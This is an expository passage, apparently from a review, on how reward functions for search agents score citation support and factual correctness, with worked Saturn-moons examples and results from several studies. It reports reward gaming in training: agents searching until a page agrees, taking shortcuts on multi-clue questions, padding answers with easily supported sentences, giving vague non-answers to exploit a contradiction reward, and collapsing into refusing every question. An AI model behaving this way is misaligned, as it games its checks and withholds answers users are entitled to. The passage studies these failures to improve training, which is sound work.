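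Citation scores don't prevent an agent from searching until it finds a source that agrees with it. Suppose an agent remembers from its training that Saturn has 274 moons. It searches and finds the German page with 293, then searches again and finds NASA's with 274. If it cites NASA, its claim gets the full support score, and the page it passed over has no effect on the citation reward. Nakano and colleagues worried about a similar problem with WebGPT's human raters, and an agent that can run many searches has more chances to find a page that agrees with it. None of these training experiments measured how often this happens. Researchers could check the agents' search logs, which record the pages an agent read but didn't cite.

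## How factual correctness is scored as a target

A reward for factual correctness should give nothing to an agent that picks the page with an outdated number of moons for Saturn. But a training program can't count the moons itself to check the answer. It can test code by running it, but for most factual questions it can only compare the answer with other text.

Developers mostly score factual correctness against one of two substitutes for the truth. For short answers, they compare the model's answer with a reference answer. For long answers, a checker compares the claims with documents it has retrieved itself.

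### Matching a stored answer

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to use a search engine while working out an answer. The model writes some reasoning and can issue a search query. The system runs the search and inserts the results into the text, and the model continues until it gives a final answer or uses up its allowance of steps. The reward for all of this is a single number:

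reward = 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer; otherwise 0

Jin and colleagues deliberately kept the reward simple, with no reward model and no points for formatting. Across seven question-answering datasets, their seven-billion-parameter model scored 41% higher in relative terms than systems that retrieved passages without this training.

The reward doesn't depend on which pages the model found or whether they support its answer. The prompt also has no instruction to cite sources, so the output has no citations to score for support.

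Exact matching also relies on the stored answer being right. Suppose a dataset lists 146 moons for Saturn. An agent that finds 293 on the German page gets 0, and one that ignores its search results and answers 146 from memory gets 1. Even with an up-to-date dataset, an agent could lose the point by writing "293 moons" instead of "293".

A judge model can recognize a correct answer even when its wording differs from the reference. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) used a DeepSeek model to decide whether a search agent's final answer agreed with the reference answer. But the grades can depend on which judge is used. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested five methods of training models to be more factual and used GPT-4o to grade the models' answers on TruthfulQA. Switching to another judge changed up to a third of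 the grades. TruthfulQA answers are often full sentences, which are harder to grade, and judges probably agree more about names and numbers.

### How exact match compares with ratings of support

Bohnet and colleagues scored their question-answering systems both by exact match with reference answers and by human AIS ratings. The table shows the best system of each design.

| How the system works | Exact match | AIS |
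|---|---|---|
| Retrieves passages, then answers from them | 41.1% | 65.5% |
| Answers from memory, then searches for a supporting passage | 49.5% | 55.6% |
| The same, with far fewer training examples and a keyword search | 39.5% | 48.6% |
| Gives an answer and a Wikipedia address from memory | 50.1% | 46.0% |

The system with the highest exact-match score had the lowest AIS score, which fits the weak correlation (0.45) between the two measures across all the systems.

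Some of this difference is unavoidable, since exact match ignores the citation. Two versions of the retrieval system generated answers the same way, and both scored 53.3% on exact match. Raters found 51.0% of answers attributable for the version that always cited the top search result, and 63.3% for the version that cited the highest-ranked passage containing its answer.

But part of the gap comes from errors in the correctness score. When Bohnet and colleagues examined cases where the two measures disagreed, they found right answers that exact match had rejected. One system named Julie Kavner as the voice of Marge Simpson, but the reference answer was "Julie Deborah Kavner". Another question asked when Clemson last won the college football national championship. The system answered 2018 and cited a supporting passage, but the reference answer was still 2016. Other questions had several valid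 answers. Asked where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from, a system said China, but the dataset accepted only England or the East India Company.

For the first system in the table, at least 24% of answers were attributable but didn't match a reference answer. That group includes right answers like these and false answers that rest on a wrong source, so not all of the 24% are supported falsehoods. Bohnet and colleagues don't report how many were of each kind.

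These errors would do more harm in a reward than in an evaluation. A model trained on the Clemson question would lose reward for finding the newer result and gain it for repeating the old one. Differences in wording are less serious because the model can learn the dataset's style, although that doesn't make its answers more correct.

### Checking claims against retrieved documents

A biography or a research report has no single reference answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split such texts into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked every fact against a chosen source:

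FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the answer

This measure barely changed when Huang and colleagues trained a model on citation and correctness rewards. In the original study, Min and colleagues had people check biographies written by three systems against English Wikipedia. The checkers found support for 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from Perplexity, which could search the web. Each biography cost about $4 to check, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves passages and uses a language model to judge whether each fact is supported.

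Despite its name, FActScore measures whether a given source supports a fact, rather than whether the fact is "globally true or false", as Min and colleagues put it. Citation recall also measures support, but there the answering model picks the text that the judge reads. In FActScore the checker chooses the source, so a model can't improve its score by searching for a page that agrees with it.

Perplexity's results show why a separate check is useful. About 36% of its supported sentences had citations, as did about 38% of its unsupported ones. These figures count only whether a citation was present, but they mean a reader could not have used that to decide which sentences to believe.

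VeriScore, a later method, replaces Wikipedia with web search and skips statements that nobody could verify. It originally took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds and used the result in a reward:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that the search results support. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The weights on detail and general quality are λ and μ. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

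The score includes the judge's preference because a model can make many supported claims without answering the question. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

A comparison of training with and without the judge's preference measured the same problem. Rewarding only the share of supported claims raised that share from 45.0% to 69.7% across six benchmarks, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the starting model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding the judge's preference gave 68.1% supported claims and a win rate of 54.4%. The main version left out the detail term because a large weight on it brought the irrelevant facts back.

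This kind of check also treats a true claim as false when the search finds no support for it. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Among the claims on which the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct for 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on these verdicts would presumably learn to favor well-documented facts over obscure ones, even when it could state both correctly.

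### A reward for avoiding contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) handles missing evidence by checking whether the documents contradict an answer rather than whether they support it.

The questions were real ones that people had put to OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 was used to select those whose stored responses contained checkable facts. Each stored response was then entered into Google, and up to ten of the resulting web pages were saved. Questions with fewer than three pages were dropped.

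During training, the model writes several answers to each question. For each answer, a BM25 search selects the eight most relevant extracts from the saved pages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against these extracts for contradictions. The answer gets a reward of 1 if Qwen3-32B finds none and 0 if it finds any. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards, with the usual drift penalty, to update the model.

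| What the documents say about a claim | VeriScore | Contradiction check |
|---|---|---|
| They support it | Counts as factual | No effect |
| They don't mention it | Counts as not factual | No effect |
| They contradict it | Counts as not factual | The whole answer gets 0 |

The method reduced the share of claims scored as incorrect in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. On two sets of short questions, the model's average share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Training the same model with a VeriScore reward instead lowered these shares to 40.6% and 42.3%, respectively.

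After training, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in incorrect claims. On PopQA, one of the sets of short questions, the model declined to answer 55% of the time. Its share of wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, and its share of right answers from about 20% to 18%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the model to guess anyway, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

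These results are fairly convincing because they hold under both substitutes for truth used in scoring: retrieved documents for long answers and reference answers for short questions.

"I don't know" gets a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing, and so does a short, vague answer. Only the drift penalty keeps the model from always answering this way. When the penalty was too small, the model learned to write brief, uninformative replies, and tripling the penalty stopped this.

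### When independent evidence helps

An agent might answer that Saturn has 274 moons and cite NASA's page. If the checker has retrieved only the German page, which gives 293, both VeriScore and the contradiction check will reject the claim. A checker that uses independent evidence can therefore catch a false claim that the cited page supports, as long as the checker's documents are correct on that point.

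If the checker finds NASA's page instead, it will approve the old number and reject the current one. This can happen even when the agent and the checker search separately, because websites copy figures from each other and old pages stay online. Suppose seven in ten pages about Saturn's moons give the number as 274 and three in ten give it as 293. A checker that reads one of them at random will approve 274 in 70% of cases and 293 in 30%, so training would favour the outdated number.

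Reading more pages doesn't necessarily help. If the extracts for the contradiction check included both numbers, either answer would contradict one of them and get 0 under a strict reading of the rule, while "I don't know" would get 1. Min and colleagues state that FActScore assumes the source doesn't contradict itself, and they chose biographies and Wikipedia partly because these come reasonably close to meeting that assumption.

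In one exception, Perplexity wrote that the 2014 film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. A sentence in Wikipedia made the same claim, but a table there listed only one such award. The researchers noticed the conflict and judged the sentence wrong. An automatic checker that retrieved only the sentence would have marked the claim correct, because the answer and the evidence contained the same mistake.

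The evidence in the experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues was not fully independent either. The stored response, which they call the "ground-truth response", presumably came from the OpenAI model in the original conversation. Searching with its text would tend to return pages that agree with it, including on any points it got wrong. They also saved the pages before training began, so the evidence could not reflect later changes in the facts.

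Training can also avoid slow searches by using what the model already knows. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that works without retrieval and keeps a model close to the starting model's verified knowledge, which should discourage it from inventing things. Such a reward seems poorly suited to questions whose answers change, because the starting model would not know about, for example, a moon announced after its training.

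The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of training method. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies twice, first against web search results and then against each person's Wikipedia article. Although the biographies were no less accurate, the switch to Wikipedia lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers, and changed their ranking. Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

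Amatya and colleagues also trained the same Llama model with all five methods and found no substantial improvement over the untrained model. They gave one of the five, the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, only about a tenth of its original training, so its poor result is weak evidence against the method. They did not test the contradiction check.

### What outcome rewards leave out

An exact-match reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a correct answer that took ten searches to establish. It also gives a wrong guess the same score as "I don't know". Other rewards score those two differently. KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues retested, has a correctness score of 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, guessing scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so guessing is better than declining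 only when p is above two thirds.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | When guessing earns more than declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | Whenever p is above 0 |
| KnowRL's correctness score | 2 | −1 | 1 | When p is above 2/3 |
| Contradiction check | 1 | 0 | 1 | Never |

The last row assumes that the documents expose every wrong answer. Rewarding abstention is sensitive to the training setup. When Amatya and colleagues ran KnowRL with its published learning rate, or without the initial fine-tuning, the model collapsed into refusing to answer.

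Lucky guesses are most common when there are few possible answers. In fact-checking, for example, a system often chooses between only two or three verdicts. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) argues that rewarding the right verdict can make verdicts more accurate, but that training a system to write good reports also requires more detailed feedback, including on the evidence.

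Shortcuts are a bigger problem on complex questions. A question might describe a person through ten linked facts, and an agent could find someone who fits two of them and stop. Zhang, Lv and colleagues trained agents on such questions with only an outcome reward. In the cases they examined, the agent tended to settle on an answer from the last few clues without checking the others.

This strategy worked as long as the agent could do only a limited amount of searching. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, outcome training raised the larger agent's accuracy from 12.2% to 16.0% when it could use 64,000 tokens, the same limit as in training. With 128,000 tokens, however, the training lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 18.9%. The training seems to have taught the agent to finish quickly, making it worse at harder questions that need more checking.

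The agent's answers also became less well supported. Zhang, Lv and colleagues took BrowseComp questions that all the agents could solve and broke each into about ten facts that a complete solution should establish. Before outcome training, the pages the agent cited supported 6.2 of these facts on average. Afterwards they supported 5.3, and the number of cited pages fell from 3.8 to 3.5. These declines are modest, and a judge model counted the supported facts, though it agreed with people on 95% of the 164 such verdicts that the researchers checked by hand. To counter the decline, the researchers added a reward for supported facts to the outcome reward.

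These agents had learned to cite sources before the outcome training began, but other agents may never learn to. Shao and colleagues compared DR Tulu with five open research agents, including Search-R1, and none of the five gave any citations, even in long reports. The five agents therefore scored zero on the citation measures of ScholarQA-CS2 and could not attempt the questions on genetic variants, which required verifiable sources.

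The comparison doesn't show that outcome rewards removed an existing habit of citing. These agents had trained mainly on questions with short answers that a program or judge can easily check, and Search-R1's reward would have been the same with a good source, a bad source or no source.

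## Rules for combining support and correctness in one reward

Developers who want answers to be both correct and supported by their citations have to combine two scores into one reward, because an outcome reward does not depend on the citations and a citation reward does not depend on whether the source is right. The rule they choose determines what the model learns when no draft is both true and supported. The simplest rules add or multiply the scores.

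### Adding the scores

Huang and colleagues add support and correctness together, giving +0.2 or −0.2 for each key fact, sentence and citation. The four answers about Saturn's moons have one sentence and one citation each, and we assume that the dataset's only key fact is the current count of 293.

| Answer | Key fact | Sentence | Citation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 293, citing a page that gives 293 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
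| B: 274, citing a page that gives 274 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| C: 293, citing a page that gives 274 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| D: 274, citing a page that gives 293 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

The supported falsehood (B) scores 0.4 higher than the unsupported truth (C) because this rule counts support twice and truth once. For C to score higher, the weight on the key fact would have to exceed the combined weight of the two citation terms, which is 0.4.

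Longer answers reduce the relative weight of correctness further. Each extra sentence with a good citation adds 0.4, while the key fact is worth 0.2 however long the answer is. If B adds two more supported sentences about Saturn, its total rises to 1.0, which is more than the short version of A gets. A could add the same two sentences and reach 1.4, so the correct answer still scores higher when both are the same length. In a five-sentence answer with one key fact, correctness contributes at most 0.2 of a possible 2.2.

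Despite this, correctness stayed roughly level in Huang and colleagues' experiments while citation scores rose. The preference for B over C matters only when a source conflicts with the dataset's answer, which is probably uncommon in the datasets they used. We can't tell from their averages what the model learned from the conflicts that did occur.

### Multiplying them

Zhang, Lv and colleagues, who had found that outcome rewards encourage shortcuts, made support count only when the final answer is correct. Their method, C-GRPO (2026), builds on a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, eight in their case, and the training program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

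advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely. In C-GRPO the reward is

R = (1 − a) × outcome + a × outcome × rubric score

The outcome is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The rubric score measures support, and the program divides it by the highest rubric score in the group. Zhang, Lv and colleagues set a to 0.3, which gives a reward of 1 to A, 0.7 to C, and 0 to B and D.

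C now earns a higher reward than B, and B earns no more than D. Whether training makes C more likely depends on the other answers in the group. If they are all of type A, C falls below the average and becomes less likely. If they are all of type B, perhaps because the search returned only NASA's page, C has the highest reward and the model learns to answer from memory.

### How the rubric measures support

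The training questions are long chains of clues. One starts with an entity that raises money for three health organizations, then leads to a hospital whose name suggests a guesthouse of God, a city famous for its stone buildings, the city's bus station and a major highway. The question is which body took over a scenic stretch of that highway in the early 1970s, and the answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission in Ontario.

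Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with a placeholder for every name the agent has to discover. During training, a judge model takes the agent's final response through three steps:

1. **Names.** The judge looks for the name behind each placeholder. A response that never names the city gets no credit for any fact about the city.
2. **Support.** For each remaining fact, the judge checks whether the cited pages fully support it. The program reads at most 20 cited pages, so that an agent can't raise its score by citing everything it found.
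3. **Connection.** The program keeps only the facts that link to the final answer through other supported facts. A hospital with the right kind of name in the wrong city might satisfy one clue, but nothing would connect it to the road.

The rubric score is the share of all facts that pass every step. Because the program then divides by the best score in the group, an incomplete response can still get the full reward. If a question has ten facts and the best response establishes five, a correct response with those five gets 1. A correct response with two gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82.

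B could get a perfect rubric score because it gives a number that NASA's page supports, and the names don't have to match the ones used to build the question. Its reward is zero only because the rubric score is multiplied by the outcome.

### Results against outcome-only training

The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp for models with four billion and 30 billion parameters, which trained with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

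| Model and token limit in the test | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward only | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 64,000 | 7.7% | 12.9% | 13.9% |
| 4B, 128,000 | 14.1% | 14.7% | 17.5% |
| 30B, 64,000 | 12.2% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| 30B, 128,000 | 20.5% | 18.9% | 24.8% |

C-GRPO's advantage is larger when the agents can search more than they could in training. At the higher limit, the advantage averaged 8.0 percentage points for the small model and 6.0 for the large one across four benchmarks.

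On the question about the road, the agent trained only on outcomes stopped after 21 rounds with the right answer. In its reasoning, it suggested Ottawa or St. Paul as the city and didn't investigate further. The C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited pages for the other clues too. The shortcut didn't lead to a wrong answer there, but it did on a BrowseComp question about a spy who had helped a journalist research a novel. The outcome-trained agent picked a well-known American journalist who writes spy novels, while the C-GRPO agent worked through the clues and found the right answer, an Australian.

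C-GRPO also improved support. On the questions that all the agents could solve, the cited pages supported 6.6 of about ten facts, compared with 5.3 after outcome-only training. About a third of the facts still had no support, even though the final answers were right.

Here a reward for support made answers more accurate, while Huang and colleagues' citation rewards mostly did not, probably because the rewards count different things as support. Huang and colleagues reward any sentence that a passage backs up, so a model can increase its reward by adding sentences that are easy to support. The C-GRPO rubric counts only facts mentioned in the question, and an agent that looks for evidence of each one is also testing its candidate answer.

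Zhang, Lv and colleagues tried other values of a with the small model. The average over the four benchmarks was 28.7% with a at 0, 30.8% at 0.1, 36.6% at 0.3 and 32.4% at 0.5. They think the higher weight at 0.5 makes training focus less on finding the right answer. But C still gets 0.5 and B still gets 0 at that setting, so the answers rank in the same order. The BrowseComp results alone are less regular, with 13.0% at 0.1 and 17.0% at 0.5, so some of the variation may be noise.

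### Giving credit to wrong answers

Zhang, Lv and colleagues also tested an additive version, in which wrong answers could earn the rubric part of the reward. The small model's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 14.1% before reinforcement learning to 13.3% after it.

This version would score the correct answer C above the wrong answer B, at 0.7 to 0.3, but it causes trouble in groups that contain no correct answer, which are common early in training. Suppose four answers in a group are type B and four are type D. The rewards are 0.3 and 0, with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so every B gets an advantage of +1 and training makes a wrong answer more likely. Reducing the rubric weight to 0.03 wouldn't help, because the standard deviation would shrink with it and B's advantage would still be +1. Under C-GRPO, all eight answers get 0, so the group has no effect.

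Failed attempts may still contain good searches. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *STAMP* that 7% of the steps in incorrect attempts turned up useful evidence. Their method leaves the reward unchanged and traces each supporting page back to the search step that first found it. That step gets a credit c between 0 and a cap below 1. The method then multiplies the step's advantage by 1 + c if the advantage is positive and by 1 − c if it is negative. With a credit of 0.2, an advantage of +1 becomes +1.2, and −1 becomes −0.8. Training therefore discourages a useful search in a failed attempt less, but never encourages the model to imitate a wrong answer.

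Adding this to outcome-only training raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on BrowseComp, 5.5 on its Chinese counterpart and 3.0 on a third search benchmark. Xu and colleagues also report that agents answered correctly 18.0% of the time when they had found none of the target evidence, and 69.1% of the time when they had verified a relation between the entities in the question. Agents would be more likely both to find evidence and to answer correctly on easy questions, so the gap overstates how much the evidence itself helps.

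Zhang, Fan and colleagues trained a search agent on answer correctness and citation quality together, and their reward can give credit to wrong answers. They standardize each score within the group of answers, then add the scores with a weight of 2 for the outcome, 3 for citation coverage and −1 for redundancy. Coverage is the share of reference facts that the cited pages contain, regardless of the agent's answer. D is wrong but cites the page with the current count, so it gets full coverage, while B gets none. In a group with one answer of each kind, ignoring redundancy, A scores 5, D 1, C −1 and B −5.

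This rule rewards an agent for finding the right page even if it then gives the wrong number. That makes sense for teaching search, but it ranks an answer that contradicts its own source above a true answer.

### Open-ended research

C-GRPO needs training questions with a short reference answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues tested whether the training also improves research reports, which have no such answer. On DeepResearch Bench, the large model scored 42.0 after C-GRPO and 39.3 after outcome-only training, while the small model scored 37.5 and 34.8, respectively. As in the DR Tulu comparison, these scores cover qualities such as insight and readability, so they don't show whether the reports were more accurate.

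### When the reference answer is out of date

Both rules assume that the reference answer is right. The next table shows what happens if the dataset still lists 274 moons.

| Answer | Sum, reference 293 | Sum, reference 274 | C-GRPO, reference 293 | C-GRPO, reference 274 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

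A and B swap places under both rules. The sum still gives A some credit for its good citation, while C-GRPO gives A nothing and gives 0.7 to D, which is false and contradicts its source. Multiplying protects better against outdated sources and adding protects better against outdated reference answers, so a developer with carefully maintained reference answers should probably multiply.

Another option is to attach a date to the question. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, did this for Chinese law, where the same facts can lead to opposite conclusions about probation under the 2009 and 2023 versions of one article. More than half of their 3,584 training questions name a year, and the reference answer follows the law of that year. Their reward scores correctness and format, with no separate term for citations. The agent can also search a collection of statutes that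 excludes provisions not in force at the time.

Fan and colleagues report that their agent beat the baselines by 57.7% to 80.3% on temporal consistency. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the training and how much from the filtered collection. Dated questions keep a dataset usable for longer, since 274 will always be the right number of known moons for July 2025, but they don't supply the answer for someone who asks about today.

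### Rubrics built from searches

For questions without a reference answer, developers can have a model search for evidence and write criteria from what it finds, as Shao and colleagues did for DR Tulu. Of the criteria written after a search, 56% required specific content, compared with 22% of those a model wrote from memory. A language model rated the specific claims 97% factual in the criteria written after a search and 94% factual in those written from memory.

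The effect on training was small. After 500 steps, the average over four benchmarks was 56.7 with search-based criteria and 55.6 with criteria from memory, up from 54.7 at the start. Most of that difference came from the health questions. Zhu and colleagues, who did not test on health questions, got the opposite result in their own comparison, with 63.3 for search-based criteria and 64.8 for criteria from memory. Their DeepRubric method, which collects documents before writing the question, reached 67.1. Searching for evidence doesn't seem to be enough to produce a better rubric, but DeepRubric was better at catching planted errors, which suggests that matching criteria closely to documents helps.

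A rubric can also be out of date from the start. If the first search returns NASA's page, a criterion may require the report to give 274 moons, and B will meet it. DR Tulu can partly correct this because it writes new criteria during training from the pages the agent finds. But it also keeps the original criteria, so a rubric could end up with one criterion for each number.

In a long report, a single wrong number lowers the reward only slightly. DeepRubric has seven criteria per question on average, and the rubric makes up half of the total reward, so missing one criterion lowers the reward by about 0.07 if all criteria have equal weights.

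### Rewarding "I don't know"

Neither rule encourages an agent with poor evidence to decline to answer. C-GRPO gives "I don't know" a reward of 0, the same as B. Huang and colleagues' sum gives it −0.4 because it omits a key fact and has a sentence without a citation, so repeating the outdated count scores 0.6 higher. GopherCite declined questions by applying a threshold after training, but developers can also make declining part of the reward.

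*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a common version, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty of −λ for a wrong answer. As with KnowRL's score, answering is better than declining only when the model's chance of being right, q, is high enough:

q > λ / (1 + λ)

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 4 raises the threshold to 80%. Each penalty sets only one balance between answering and declining.

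Models in training often don't settle at the balance the formula predicts. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on multiple-choice medical questions in which declining to answer earned a reward of 0.3. One model's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it declined 41% of the questions. Another model trained with the same reward declined every question.

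Zhang, Fan and colleagues saw the same collapse with a much smaller reward. When they trained a search agent without first showing it examples of good searches, a reward of 0.05 for declining led it to decline 99.9% of questions.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains much of this. Suppose 15 of 16 answers in a group are wrong and the other is "I don't know". The advantage of declining is then about 3.9, whether its reward is 0.05 or 1. *KARL* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that groups with only wrong answers and refusals dominate what a model learns about declining. It also reports the opposite failure, in which rewarding only correct answers raises accuracy but eliminates refusals.

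To avoid the collapse, Zhang, Fan and colleagues made the reward for declining depend on the question. They first measured how often an earlier version of the agent got each question right. If that share is p, the reward for declining starts at

1 − p^γ

The paper calls γ the "courage" factor and reports its best results at γ = 0.2. At that value, declining earns about 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and about 0.45 on one it almost never gets right. Answering is better when p, the agent's chance of being right, is above roughly a quarter. The program also lowers the reward whenever the agent declines more often than expected.

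| Reward for declining (agent first trained on example searches) | Questions declined | All questions answered correctly | Attempted questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
| Depends on the question | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

The variable reward did better than the fixed one on both measures of accuracy. Compared with no reward for declining, it lowered the share of correct answers by 2.3 percentage points but greatly reduced the share of wrong ones.

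A refusal can also be useful in itself. *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives a model a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if it correctly explains what information is missing.

All of these rewards still need labels showing either which answers are right or which questions are unanswerable. They also target uncertainty, which may be absent in the case of B, since an agent that has found a clear number on a NASA page has little reason to decline.

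### Contradictions, source quality and dates

The contradiction check from Chen, Asai and colleagues can reward both truth and refusals without a reference answer. If the retrieved documents contain only the current count, A, C and "I don't know" get 1, while B and D get 0. Their reward has no term for citations, but a developer could replace the outcome in C-GRPO's formula with the check. A would then get 1, B and D would get 0, and C would get 0.7. "I don't know" would also get 0.7, since it contradicts nothing and supports nothing.

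A judge of overall quality would be a poor substitute for the check. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded a model for the overall quality of its answers, the share of incorrect claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

The combined rule would still favour "I don't know" when the documents include both counts, so the checker needs a way to choose between sources.

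A reward could score source quality, but few of these do. In one of Fan and colleagues' seven training tasks, a judge grades the quality of an answer's legal basis as well as the answer. Shao and colleagues scored the type of evidence in DR Tulu's reports on genetic variants, but only as a test after training. Scoring quality wouldn't settle the Saturn case, since both pages come from reputable agencies.

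Scoring evidence by its date is more promising. *Memory-T1* (2025) describes a reward for agents that answer questions about past conversations. The reward is a weighted sum of three scores, for the right answer, the right evidence and evidence from the right period. The third score is positive for evidence from inside the period and negative for evidence from outside it. A similar score could penalize an agent for citing a page that predates the latest discoveries, but someone would first have to label the right period for each question. For a question about Saturn's moons, that means knowing when the count last changed.

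A simpler approach is to favour newer documents. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses this when choosing documents for a model to read, though not as a training reward:

score = 0.7 × relevance + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

The newest document gets the full 0.3 for recency, one two weeks older gets 0.15, and one eight weeks older gets about 0.02. This may suit news, but the formula gives a page from last spring almost the same score as one written ten years ago. A longer half-life would fix that.

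No half-life can fix cases where the newer page is wrong, as with the August 2026 article that still gave "at least 285" moons.

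## How often support and truth come apart in current systems

The rules for combining rewards differ only on answers that are supported but false, or true but unsupported, so the choice of rule matters more if those answers are common. Tests of finished products give a rough idea of how common they are, although the companies behind most of these products don't publish their training rewards. The most useful tests score support and truth separately on the same answers. GopherCite's poor result on TruthfulQA came from such a test, but it dates from 2022 and used questions designed to provoke false answers.

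### News answers with two scores

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants answer news questions. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster told the assistants to use its own material where possible, and its journalists then rated the answers. They rated 2,709 answers in all as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on several criteria, including accuracy and sourcing. Sourcing problems included sources that didn't support the assistant's claims, as well as missing or unverifiable sources.

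The journalists found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. The rate of significant accuracy problems ranged only from 18 to 22% across the four assistants, but the rate of significant sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity.

Of Gemini's answers, 72% had a significant sourcing problem and at most 22% had a significant accuracy problem, so at least 50% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem but no significant accuracy problem. These answers most resemble answer C, which gives the right moon count but cites a page that doesn't support it, though some of them had no source.

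For Copilot and Perplexity, accuracy problems were more common than sourcing problems, so at least 3% of their answers had a significant accuracy problem without a significant sourcing problem. The true share could be as high as 22%. These answers may be like answer B, the outdated count with a page that supports it, but an answer usually makes several claims, and the false claim may not be the one with the good source.

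The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own answers from the two rounds (362 in the first, 237 in the second) suggest that accuracy and sourcing can improve separately. The share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while the share with significant sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. ChatGPT and Perplexity improved their sourcing but not their accuracy. The margins of error are wide because there were so few answers per assistant, and the BBC switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity between rounds. But Gemini's gain in accuracy is probably too large to be due to chance.

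None of this shows what the companies rewarded in training. An assistant's sourcing also depends on its search engine, its instructions and how the product displays links, and a company can change all of these without retraining the model.

The ratings also depended somewhat on who gave them. Journalists at DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found accuracy problems in 29% of answers, according to its *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. They may have seen worse answers than average or rated more strictly. The instruction to use one broadcaster's material probably also made good sourcing harder than in everyday use.

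A Polish research organization, Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, has since repeated the study in Polish. It presented the results in January 2026, and Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes them as similar to those from other countries. The EBU was still quoting its 2025 percentages in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those percentages are for assistants that ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which now have several successors, so today's rates could be quite different.

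### Old articles and satire

The EBU and BBC list outdated information among the most common accuracy problems. In some of their examples the assistant misread an up-to-date page, and in others the page itself was old. They don't report how often each happened.

When somebody asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article presumably did report a trial, so a rater checking only for support would pass the claim even though it was out of date. Copilot also used an article from 2014 and a video from 2022 to explain what NATO does. The Italian broadcaster Rai commented that this answer would have been fine the day after the meeting in the video, but not three years later.

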